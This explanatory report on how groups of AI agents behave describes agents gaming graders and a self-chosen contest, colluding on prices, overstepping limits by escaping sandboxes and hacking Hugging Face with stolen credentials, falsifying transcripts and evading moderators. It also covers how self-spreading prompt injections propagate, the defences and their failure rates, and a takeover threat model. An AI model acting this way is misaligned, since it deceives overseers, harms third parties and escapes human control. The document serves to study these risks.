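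Each agent could presumably have done its job alone, but together they kept undoing each other's work. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, interfering with each other's programs and access to the machine. Some disguised what they were doing. An agent that restores its own version is only following its instructions, but this looks like another attack to the other two, so each response gives the others a reason to escalate.

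Anthropic sorted the runs into four categories by outcome. A run ended by *force* if one agent shut the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth category was runs that were never settled.

- Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.
- Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview ended within two hours. Some Mythos Preview runs reached a truce only after one agent had shut the others out and then reversed this.
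- With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, again sometimes after a lockout.

The 98% is a large improvement, but it describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic says its Mythos models often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

A truce also may not be what the users would have wanted. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene. This is probably the best available outcome, because only people can decide which of three incompatible orders to withdraw. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language performed best.

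The agents chose what the performance contest would measure, so it was not an external check. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although the users had never agreed to a contest.

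### Collusion with and without messages

To study collusion, Anthropic used a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, known as a Bertrand game, buyers go to the cheapest seller. Economic theory predicts that sellers who play it once will undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

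If the game is repeated, however, sellers have a reason to keep prices high. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for each item and 100 people buy one in every round. If all four charge 15, each sells 25 items and earns 125 per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns 499 in that round. But if the others then cut their prices to cost, it earns almost nothing from then on. If all four had kept charging 15, each would have earned 500 after four rounds, slightly more than the seller that undercut the rest.

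When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

The evidence from the private channel is clear because the agents wrote down their agreement. The public list is weaker evidence, since competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging equal prices, though close to cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far the prices were above the wholesale price, which we would need to know to distinguish competition from collusion.

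Economists distinguish between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't. Tacit collusion is harder to detect because there are no messages to read. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can collude even if no developer intended it, and that existing law may not cover every form of such collusion. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017. The software was much simpler than a language model, but adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

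Some philosophers have argued that similar agents should cooperate with each other. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that faces a copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

Anthropic's agents didn't reliably behave this way. When they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar agents are likely to make the same choice, but their similarity doesn't determine whether they will cooperate or betray each other.

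### Would mixed groups behave differently?

The main objection to these experiments is that the agents in each group shared a model and a setting. Ashery et al. and Flint et al. tested only single-model populations, and both list mixed populations as future work. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and "won't all be Claudes".

The objection is strongest for the identical choices, since agents running on different models, or with different material in their context windows, would be less likely to give 18 branches the same name. It's weaker for the job queue and the incompatible orders, where the trouble came largely from the agents' goals. Agents on different models would still have a reason to flood a queue, and three incompatible orders would remain incompatible. The pricing game is harder to judge, because a seller running on another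 model might break the agreement but would still have a profit motive to keep prices high.

Mixing can also create new problems. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to follow American driving rules and pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow Indian rules and pull over to the left. When the two had to clear the road together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule would have worked if both copies had followed it. Populations that have settled on different conventions in a naming game could have the same difficulty when they meet.

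Many real groups use a single model. The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler all ran on Opus 4.6, and companies have practical reasons to use one model for a whole team. Researchers could repeat the queue and pricing experiments with models from several companies, and then with copies of one model that start with different histories. Comparing the results would help separate the effect of shared parameters from that of a shared context.

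## How do instructions and bad habits spread between agents?

Instructions and bad habits spread between agents because each agent reads text that others wrote, and a language model can mistake any text it reads for an instruction. An agent may also copy another agent's behaviour because that behaviour seems to work. What one agent adopts then becomes input for the next, so a single message or shortcut can change the behaviour of a whole group.

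### Why a message can act as a command

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If someone sends a bank transfer with the reference "cancel all payments", the bank's program only stores those words. A language model has no such separation. The system prompt, the user's request, a web page and another agent's message all reach it as one sequence of tokens in its context window. Labels show where each part came from, but the model has only learned to give some parts more weight than others, and it sometimes weights them wrongly.

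*Prompt injection* is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In the example of the charity that wanted T-shirts, one supplier's website might contain a line written to make AI agents rank that supplier first. The pricing agent should read the page only for prices, but it might obey the line and give the lead agent a biased table with no sign of the cause.

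A subagent that refused every instruction from another model would be useless to its lead, so an agent in a group has to judge who wrote a message and whether the writer has the authority to ask. Agents are not very good at this even when the writer is a person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat accounts and access to files. The agents sometimes carried out requests from people who weren't their owners.

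AI companies train models to prioritize system prompts over less trusted text, and some researchers have tried to give instructions and data separate channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) says these methods reduce confusion between instructions and data but don't address text that an agent saves to a file and may reload after the original conversation has ended. The paper also concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, which reverses a traditional assumption about protecting data. This is probably because saved text does nothing until an agent reads it into its context window.

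### Prompts that copy themselves

An ordinary injection affects the agent that reads it, while a self-spreading one also gets that agent to copy the text into its own output, where it can reach agents that never open the original web page or email. In March 2024, Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with Morris II, named after an early internet worm. It compromised one user's AI assistant and sent malicious prompts to other users, for example by email.

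In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that a prompt injection could also spread within a team of agents. They built chains of agents on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the first agent read an outside document and the others planned, summarised or edited. When each agent could see only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, but a self-copying one could reach the end of the chain. The self-copying injection succeeded about 20% less often in this setup than when all the agents shared the full conversation.

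GPT-4o, the stronger model, wasn't safer overall than GPT-3.5. Of the attacks that failed on GPT-4o, 66% failed because the model ignored them, compared with 9% on GPT-3.5, which more often tried to obey but made mistakes. GPT-4o was better at recognising attacks, but it also carried them out more accurately when it didn't recognise them.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 residents who talked in random pairs, with one resident compromised at the start. The text reached every resident after an average of 4.7 turns in the smallest town and about 10.7 in the largest. It spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few unaffected residents remained.

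The text spread only if the residents remembered it. They used Smallville's memory system, which favours memories that a model has rated as important. A version of the text that got the top rating spread to everyone. Another version, which GPT-4o rated 1.94 out of 10 on average, was displaced by other memories and disappeared after about three turns.

### When does a message spread?

Whether a message takes over a group depends mostly on how many agents read each copy, n, and on the chance p that a reader adopts it and passes it on. The average number of new adopters that each adopter produces is

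R = n · p.

If ten agents read each copy of a message and each has a 15% chance of adopting it, each adopter leads to an average of 1.5 more, so R is 1.5. On average, the second step adds 2.25 adopters and the tenth adds about 58. If the chance is 7.5%, R is 0.75, each step is smaller on average than the one before, and the message dies out. The expected total, including the first agent, is then 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

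Halving the number of readers has the same effect on R as halving the chance of adoption. A shared store can therefore raise R sharply by giving each message more readers. A private message may have one reader, but a post on a board used by 100 agents can have 99, and R then stays below 1 only if fewer than about 1% of readers adopt it.

Luck also matters a lot at the start. Even when R is 1.5, there is a 20% chance that all ten of the first readers ignore the message, and a 37% chance that it dies out before it becomes common. A tester who tries a message twice and sees nothing happen has learned very little. If the message starts independently in three places, the chance that it dies out in all three is only 5%.

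Growth slows as fewer agents are left to adopt the message. If a share s of the agents hasn't adopted it yet, each adopter produces n · p · s new ones. If R starts at 1.5, each adopter produces fewer than one new adopter once a third of the group has the message. With the same starting R, about 58% of a large group eventually adopts the message if all agents are equally likely to meet and each adopter passes it on only once. Agents that keep repeating it, as in Lee and Tiwari's town, can reach everyone.

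*From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted similar curves to real groups of agents with different communication patterns. It gave one agent a random codeword unrelated to the task and counted how many others repeated it. A codeword is easy to trace because other agents are unlikely to invent the same one. But agents have no reason to refuse a meaningless word, so the results may not apply to a harmful plan.

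The simple model also treats p as fixed, but it probably isn't. In the conformity experiments described earlier, agents were more likely to choose an option that many others had already chosen. A habit with an R below 1 could therefore start to grow if several agents happened to pick it up at the same time.

### What current agents pass on

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a malicious goal spread through the pieces of work that agents exchanged in groups of 30. It reached 90–100% of the agents running on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% of those on Kimi K2.6, and 60–80% of those on GPT-5.6 Luna. The spread was roughly linear, at about one new agent every two time steps for most of the models. This suggests that the frequency of exchanges, rather than the agents' resistance, limited the spread. In such a group, fewer exchanges would slow the spread and give people more time to notice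 it.

Ideas can also spread by persuasion, without a trick that overrides an agent's instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt telling it to promote a belief. They had another model rewrite that prompt over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as converted only if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief.

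A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted one of the beliefs, a love of whales. They discussed what whales meant to them and started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" alongside their programming. Harmful beliefs spread less well. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The beliefs also spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convert the rest.

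Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Two of them work at Anthropic and the other two are in its fellows programme, so it would be good for researchers elsewhere to repeat the comparison between models. The team also made it easier for the beliefs to spread by optimising them for that purpose and putting them in a system prompt.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested whether agents would continue harmful work. They gave each agent a record of such work as if it were the agent's own history, with the instruction "Continue". The four main set-ups caused harm in 40–95% of cases with this history, compared with 0–5% on ordinary tasks. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to cause harm with the history than when someone directly asked them to do the same thing.

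An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may therefore still follow one. A test that checks only whether agents invent shortcuts would make a large group look safer than it is, because one agent's rare mistake can become the next agent's starting point. However, Wu and colleagues inserted the history themselves, and an agent may trust its own apparent history more than a message from another agent. They say they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

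They also checked 14 published set-ups for testing agents to see whether supposedly separate agents could reach each other. In one, the default settings let two separate environments exchange data over a network. Switching off the network connection stopped this. A group can therefore have more possible readers than its designers think.

Changes in an agent can be hard to see. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compared what agents said in group discussions with the answers they gave privately while hostile participants tried to mislead them. By the end, 31% to 76% of the private answers had gone wrong, depending on the model. About 80% of the damage came in the first four rounds, and it rarely reversed.

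The public transcript revealed only about a third of the affected turns, the reverse of the debates described earlier, in which agents came to sound alike while they still disagreed. A short test can mislead. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest share of affected answers after the first round, 23%, but the highest at the end.

### How well do defences work?

Lee and Tiwari tried several defences that change only the text an agent sees. Labelling every message from an agent with that agent's name reduced the success rate of attacks by just 5% when used alone. Inserting a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's blocked every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted their attack. Combining the labels with the symbol stopped every attack, while combining the labels with a warning not to alter the user's instructions let through 3%.

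The 2024 results were for handwritten attacks on older models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four defences built into the system's design reduced this to 4.2%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 17 attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

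Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in each agent's system prompt made the agents almost completely immune to them. Most of Lee and Tiwari's defences did little on their own. The warning may have worked better because the models were newer, and because a belief that has to persuade its readers may be easier to resist than text written to look like a user's command. A belief bred to convert agents that had read the warning might do better, as the adapted attack did in 2024.

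Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences against malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. Restricting agents' tools avoids some of this trade-off, and would also have kept the charity's agents from submitting the quote form. But an agent that can't send email can still pass what it has read to one that can, so the restrictions have to cover every agent the information could reach, not just the first.

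### How cheating spread through a swarm

In a Google DeepMind case study of September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a formal language for proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open conjectures, and nobody attacked the agents. Clark quotes the study at length in *Import AI 472*.

Each agent had a persona with a randomly chosen field of mathematics, and the prompts presented the group as researchers at a conference. The agents could post on a public message board and send each other private messages. They also shared a library, to which the program added every proof that the grader accepted. The system prompt forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect any attempt and give no credit.

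After 57 minutes, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a worthless proof as real. The program filed the proof in the library. Other agents looking there for useful techniques worked out what prover-theta had done and saved the method in their own notes. Some also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to "solve" the other 34 problems.

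An external check normally keeps bad work from spreading, but in this case the grader's approval caused it to spread, because every accepted proof went straight into a library of apparently successful work.

The researchers divided the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Disregarded the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
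| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

The 14% in the headline of The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* combines the first two groups. The figure is correct, but it understates how tempting the flaw was, because most agents never knew about it. Excluding prover-theta, 37 agents noticed the flaw and 13 of them (35%) used it. That share might have changed if the problems had lasted longer, since more agents would have found out about the flaw and more objectors might have given in.

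The converts changed their minds because of what they saw happen to others. Prover-mu at first took the threat of zero credit seriously, but after false proofs had entered the library without penalty, it wrote that the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". The threat was a prediction about what would happen to cheats, and the library contained evidence that it was wrong. A prompt that gave a reason for honesty, without a threat, would at least not have been open to this objection.

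Competition added to the pressure to cheat. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. An honest agent could work on a hard proof for a long time and then lose the problem to an agent that had spent almost no effort on it. According to tbreak, prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" but started cheating after losing problems this way. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as fewer problems remained.

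More agents objected than cheated. Prover-beta examined the library, told other agents that they had been "swindled", filed complaints and stopped work until someone restored the rules. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Several agents, including some converts, suggested repairs to the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the complaints while the experiment ran, and the objectors had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise another agent. They could only try to persuade the others, and 27 minutes left little time for that. Refusing to work may have helped the cheats by leaving them fewer competitors. Prover-rho's public warning also named the general method, so an undecided agent could have learned from it what to try.

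All 100 agents had the same parameters and core prompts, so the split must have come from their personae, chance, and what each had read by the time it noticed the flaw. The conference setting may also have contributed, since stories about scientists often include outrage at fraud. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke.

The study describes only one environment and has no comparison that isolates the causes. Researchers could run it again but keep each problem open after the first accepted proof. If the converts then stayed honest, competition was the main reason they changed. Researchers could also delay adding proofs to the library to see how much the cheating depended on agents copying from it. OpenAI's agents also shared shortcuts on a German wiki and during the Hugging Face incident, but on channels that nobody had set up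 for them, which the next section covers. The Indian Express quotes the DeepMind researchers' case for using open, monitored channels instead, which is a question of human control.

### Personae that people pass on

People can spread text between AIs that aren't connected to each other. Adele Lopez described this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. A chatbot takes on a persona in conversation with a user and writes a prompt meant to bring out the same persona elsewhere. The user copies the prompt into another chatbot or posts it for other people to try. This forms a feedback loop in which a person, rather than a program, passes messages between agents.

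The spreading model applies here too, with more steps that can fail. Suppose 1,000 people read a post with such a prompt, 2% of them try it, the persona appears for half of those, and 5% of that half go on to post a prompt of their own. These figures are invented, but they give

R = 1,000 · 0.02 · 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.5,

and the persona would die out unless something else kept bringing it back. If 20% posted a prompt instead of 5%, R would be 2. A small group of very enthusiastic users could therefore make a large difference.

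It is unclear how common this is. Someone who pastes in such a prompt and gets an ordinary answer has little reason to post about it, so public examples don't show how often the prompts fail. Users may also be role-playing or editing what the chatbot wrote. Moltbook had a similar problem, because nobody could be sure who had written a post.

Personae may also resemble each other simply because the models have similar tendencies, which lead many users to similar personae independently. *Mind Viruses* gives this some support. Although no users passed prompts from one chatbot to another in its experiments, the prompts that evolved often had the same style whatever belief they promoted, with references to consciousness, persistence and science fiction, and words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes".

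The style might have survived because it helps an idea spread, which would fit Lopez's account. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the style wasn't strictly necessary. Also, a model, Kimi K2.5, wrote all the variations with the aim of creating a belief that would spread through a community of agents, so it may simply have written the way it expected such a belief to sound.

A controlled test would be fairly easy. Researchers could paste a collection of these prompts into new conversations with several chatbots, and paste ordinary persona prompts of the same length into separate conversations for comparison. They could then count how often the chatbot keeps the persona and writes a prompt for others to copy without being asked. This would measure how well the prompts work on the models. Finding out how many people pass them on would require a random sample of real conversations, which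 only the companies that run the chatbots have.

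## Have agents organised themselves against their instructions?

Agents have organised themselves against their instructions in at least one well-documented case, and probably in two. In both cases, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents created their own shared stores without being asked. In the first, agents answering research questions pooled their results on a German wiki. In the second, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart built a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

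### Answers on a German wiki

According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages over six weeks on DSEwiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. They posted under 3,700 names, but there may have been fewer agents, since one agent can use several names. The four researchers who discovered the messages could see only what the agents had posted. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

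The agents seem to have been doing web research with a time limit. OpenAI had intended to let them only read web pages, but they found a way to write to them too. According to the researchers' account, which Clark quotes, the agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. TechSpot reports that some agents received questions that others had already answered, so they could copy an answer instead of doing the research.

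*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. In the week after 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", and one agent posted a notice telling others where to find its copy. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stepped in, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

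The backups are good evidence that agents were maintaining the wiki for each other. It's less clear that they disobeyed an instruction, because the researchers worked only from the posts and can't say whether anyone had told the agents not to communicate. But the agents also traded tips for getting round their restrictions, and one reported using a tip successfully 14 minutes after another agent posted it. At least some of them must have known what the restrictions were for.

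Willison suggests that training may have led so many agents to the same obscure site, if agents that used the wiki scored well and training reinforced what they had done. Agents running on the same model might also have reached the site independently, just as 18 of 30 agents in Anthropic's experiment chose the same branch name. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this is unconfirmed and most of the new sites have no known link to a particular company. The sites include a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made close to 30 edits, according to Fortune (2026). The number of unrelated sites suggests that agents were trying whatever worked, though training could still have favoured the sites where they succeeded.

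OpenAI has disputed that the activity on the wiki was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

### A request for help

In the second incident, investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings from six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

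The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

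The agents broke the isolation that OpenAI had intended for them and tried to mislead the program that would grade their work.

It started on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that other agents could read short texts it left in a shared system. The agent's first message named its task, described the obstacle in two words and ended with "SEEK_IDEA". It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task.

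Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some had been very excited to find the board. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that it had started this, and wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

It was partly right, since other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents had already used the same system to communicate in May, and were doing so again in late June. OpenAI wiped the system on 6 July, and the agents in the new test were exchanging messages within about 20 hours of the first runs. So the group didn't depend on a single unusual agent coming up with the idea.

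### How one agent became coordinator

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same impossible task found the board. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. It told the founder that it had a much larger budget left and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that PHASEONE[big] could take over the research.

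PHASEONE[big] acted as coordinator, though nobody had appointed it. It had a summary of what the group knew and plenty of time left to run, and it decided early to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, and during its active periods it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 (30%) had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

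In one project, PHASEONE[big] tried to find out how the grading program worked. It put several agents in charge and told them to recruit others whose budgets were nearly exhausted. After many failed attempts, one recruit, URI23816B, looked especially promising, and a dozen or more agents offered it suggestions and files. Its experiment revealed a small part of what the group was trying to learn. Companies deliberately build similar arrangements of lead agents and subagents, but here no program made any agent accept an assignment.

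Stopping PHASEONE[big], the board's best-known coordinator, would probably not have stopped the group. About 90% of the assignments came from other agents, and different projects had different leaders. The agents JAN183411 and LILY helped coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, in which PHASEONE[big] played a minor part. It sent some agents to look there for something it needed, but they found nothing, and it seems to have dropped out while the attack continued.

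Leaving out files, 53% of the messages shared information or ideas rather than giving orders, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% were about coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

The agents also developed rules. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from changing something, and gave shared resources an "owner". On 9 July one agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same because the main board had become too crowded, and the practice spread. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off something it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 published a key that day.

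These rules worked unevenly. When the owner of a shared file didn't respond, one agent tested a replacement, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then installed it. The owner later returned and thanked the agent. Another agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

### How agents persuaded each other to risk their runs

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that performed them or make it fail its own task, so recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. Within hours of the first message, the group had worked out how to obtain flags without completing the tasks. But the agents concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had first seen its flag the wrong way. They called such agents "poisoned". The recruiters' main argument depended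 on this belief about the grading.

A recruiter could therefore tell a poisoned agent that its score was already lost, but its experiment might help hundreds of others. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent reminded it that it was poisoned and wrote "please honor commit". In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against wasting its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead with the experiment.

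EARLY[big] was reluctant because it still had a very large budget. It gave in after others urged it to, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agent 53927 announced an experiment and then sent no further messages. After about ten minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

At least one agent resisted this logic. Agent 49903 had proposed a series of risky experiments that several others tried. When its turn came, it decided the danger to its score outweighed the benefit and cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its work.

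An agent loses little by sacrificing a run that it expects to fail anyway, so these cases are weaker evidence of altruism than they may seem. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw few signs of agents using the group's work without contributing. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this behaviour. The investigation didn't cover training, so they couldn't check.

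The belief behind the sacrifices, that a grader read transcripts, was apparently false. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never used such a grader, so agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Much of the group's research, and most of its interest in Hugging Face, was about getting past this supposed grader.

The group had no good way to find this out. An agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it couldn't tell the others its score. Agents kept passing the claim on, beginning with the founder's handover to PHASEONE[big]. The result of the external check never reached the board, so the agents could rely only on each other's opinions.

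### Why objections didn't stop the attack

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

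| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, so most agents probably joined because they saw an opportunity and others already pursuing it.

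Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers wanted the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but searching for solutions can look much like searching for information about a grader. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of their aim, though the table suggests that most wanted both the solutions and information about the grader.

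The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that OpenAI intended it to hack Hugging Face. One agent noted that it had permission to attack only the program in its task. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." "Peers doing it" is an argument from conformity, which becomes more persuasive as more agents accept it.

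Some agents did object. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused to use a credential that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, but went on exploring the company's systems. A third discovered it could send email and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Agent 38148c vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. 38148c was apparently the same agent that had posted the stolen credentials and found the way in.

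So a veto could stop a particular act when an agent asked for permission first. An agent that thought the whole attack was wrong could leave, but the others could continue without it. There was also nobody outside the group to appeal to. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent went on to do it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, but its users were the agents carrying out the attack. In DeepMind's experiment with cheating provers, a much larger share of the agents that noticed the problem complained, but nobody was reading the complaints.

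The agents on the board were also a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 were probably no more than 6% of the total, and most found the board while looking for ways to cheat. The 90% participation rate therefore doesn't show what a typical agent would do if invited to join.

Most of the runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group stopped them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The company says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to such tests. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said in Helsinki in November that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

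### How far to trust the investigation

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and no one could have read them all in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read them and select passages for people to check. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers look better coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were.

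GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

The message counts and direct quotations are the most reliable findings. The motives in the table are among the least reliable, because the investigators had no time to inspect those classifications closely. The data's coverage is good, since an analysis agent that tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. An earlier set of transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned of the altered records only after OpenAI gave them a fuller set on their third visit. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently all as small tests.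 Subtler changes would have been harder to find.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

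### A warning, a training effect or a security failure?

In a personal post, Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion than the three investigators did in their joint report. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the AI cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running on a company's own computers. Such a group could weaken the systems meant to detect it, recruit newer models and gain influence as the company handed more work to AI. She doesn't predict that all of this will happen within six months.

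The strongest evidence for Cotra's view is that the group's projects outlasted its members. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor, and a later wave of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. The agents also worked hard to falsify records, and Cotra argues that they could have directed the same effort at people.

However, the agents mostly didn't organise themselves against their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak examples of agents trying to hide from people, and the group collapsed when most of its runs ended. "More than halfway" is also an impression, since nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe is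 close to zero. That is an impression too, and his business depends on people sharing AI models freely.

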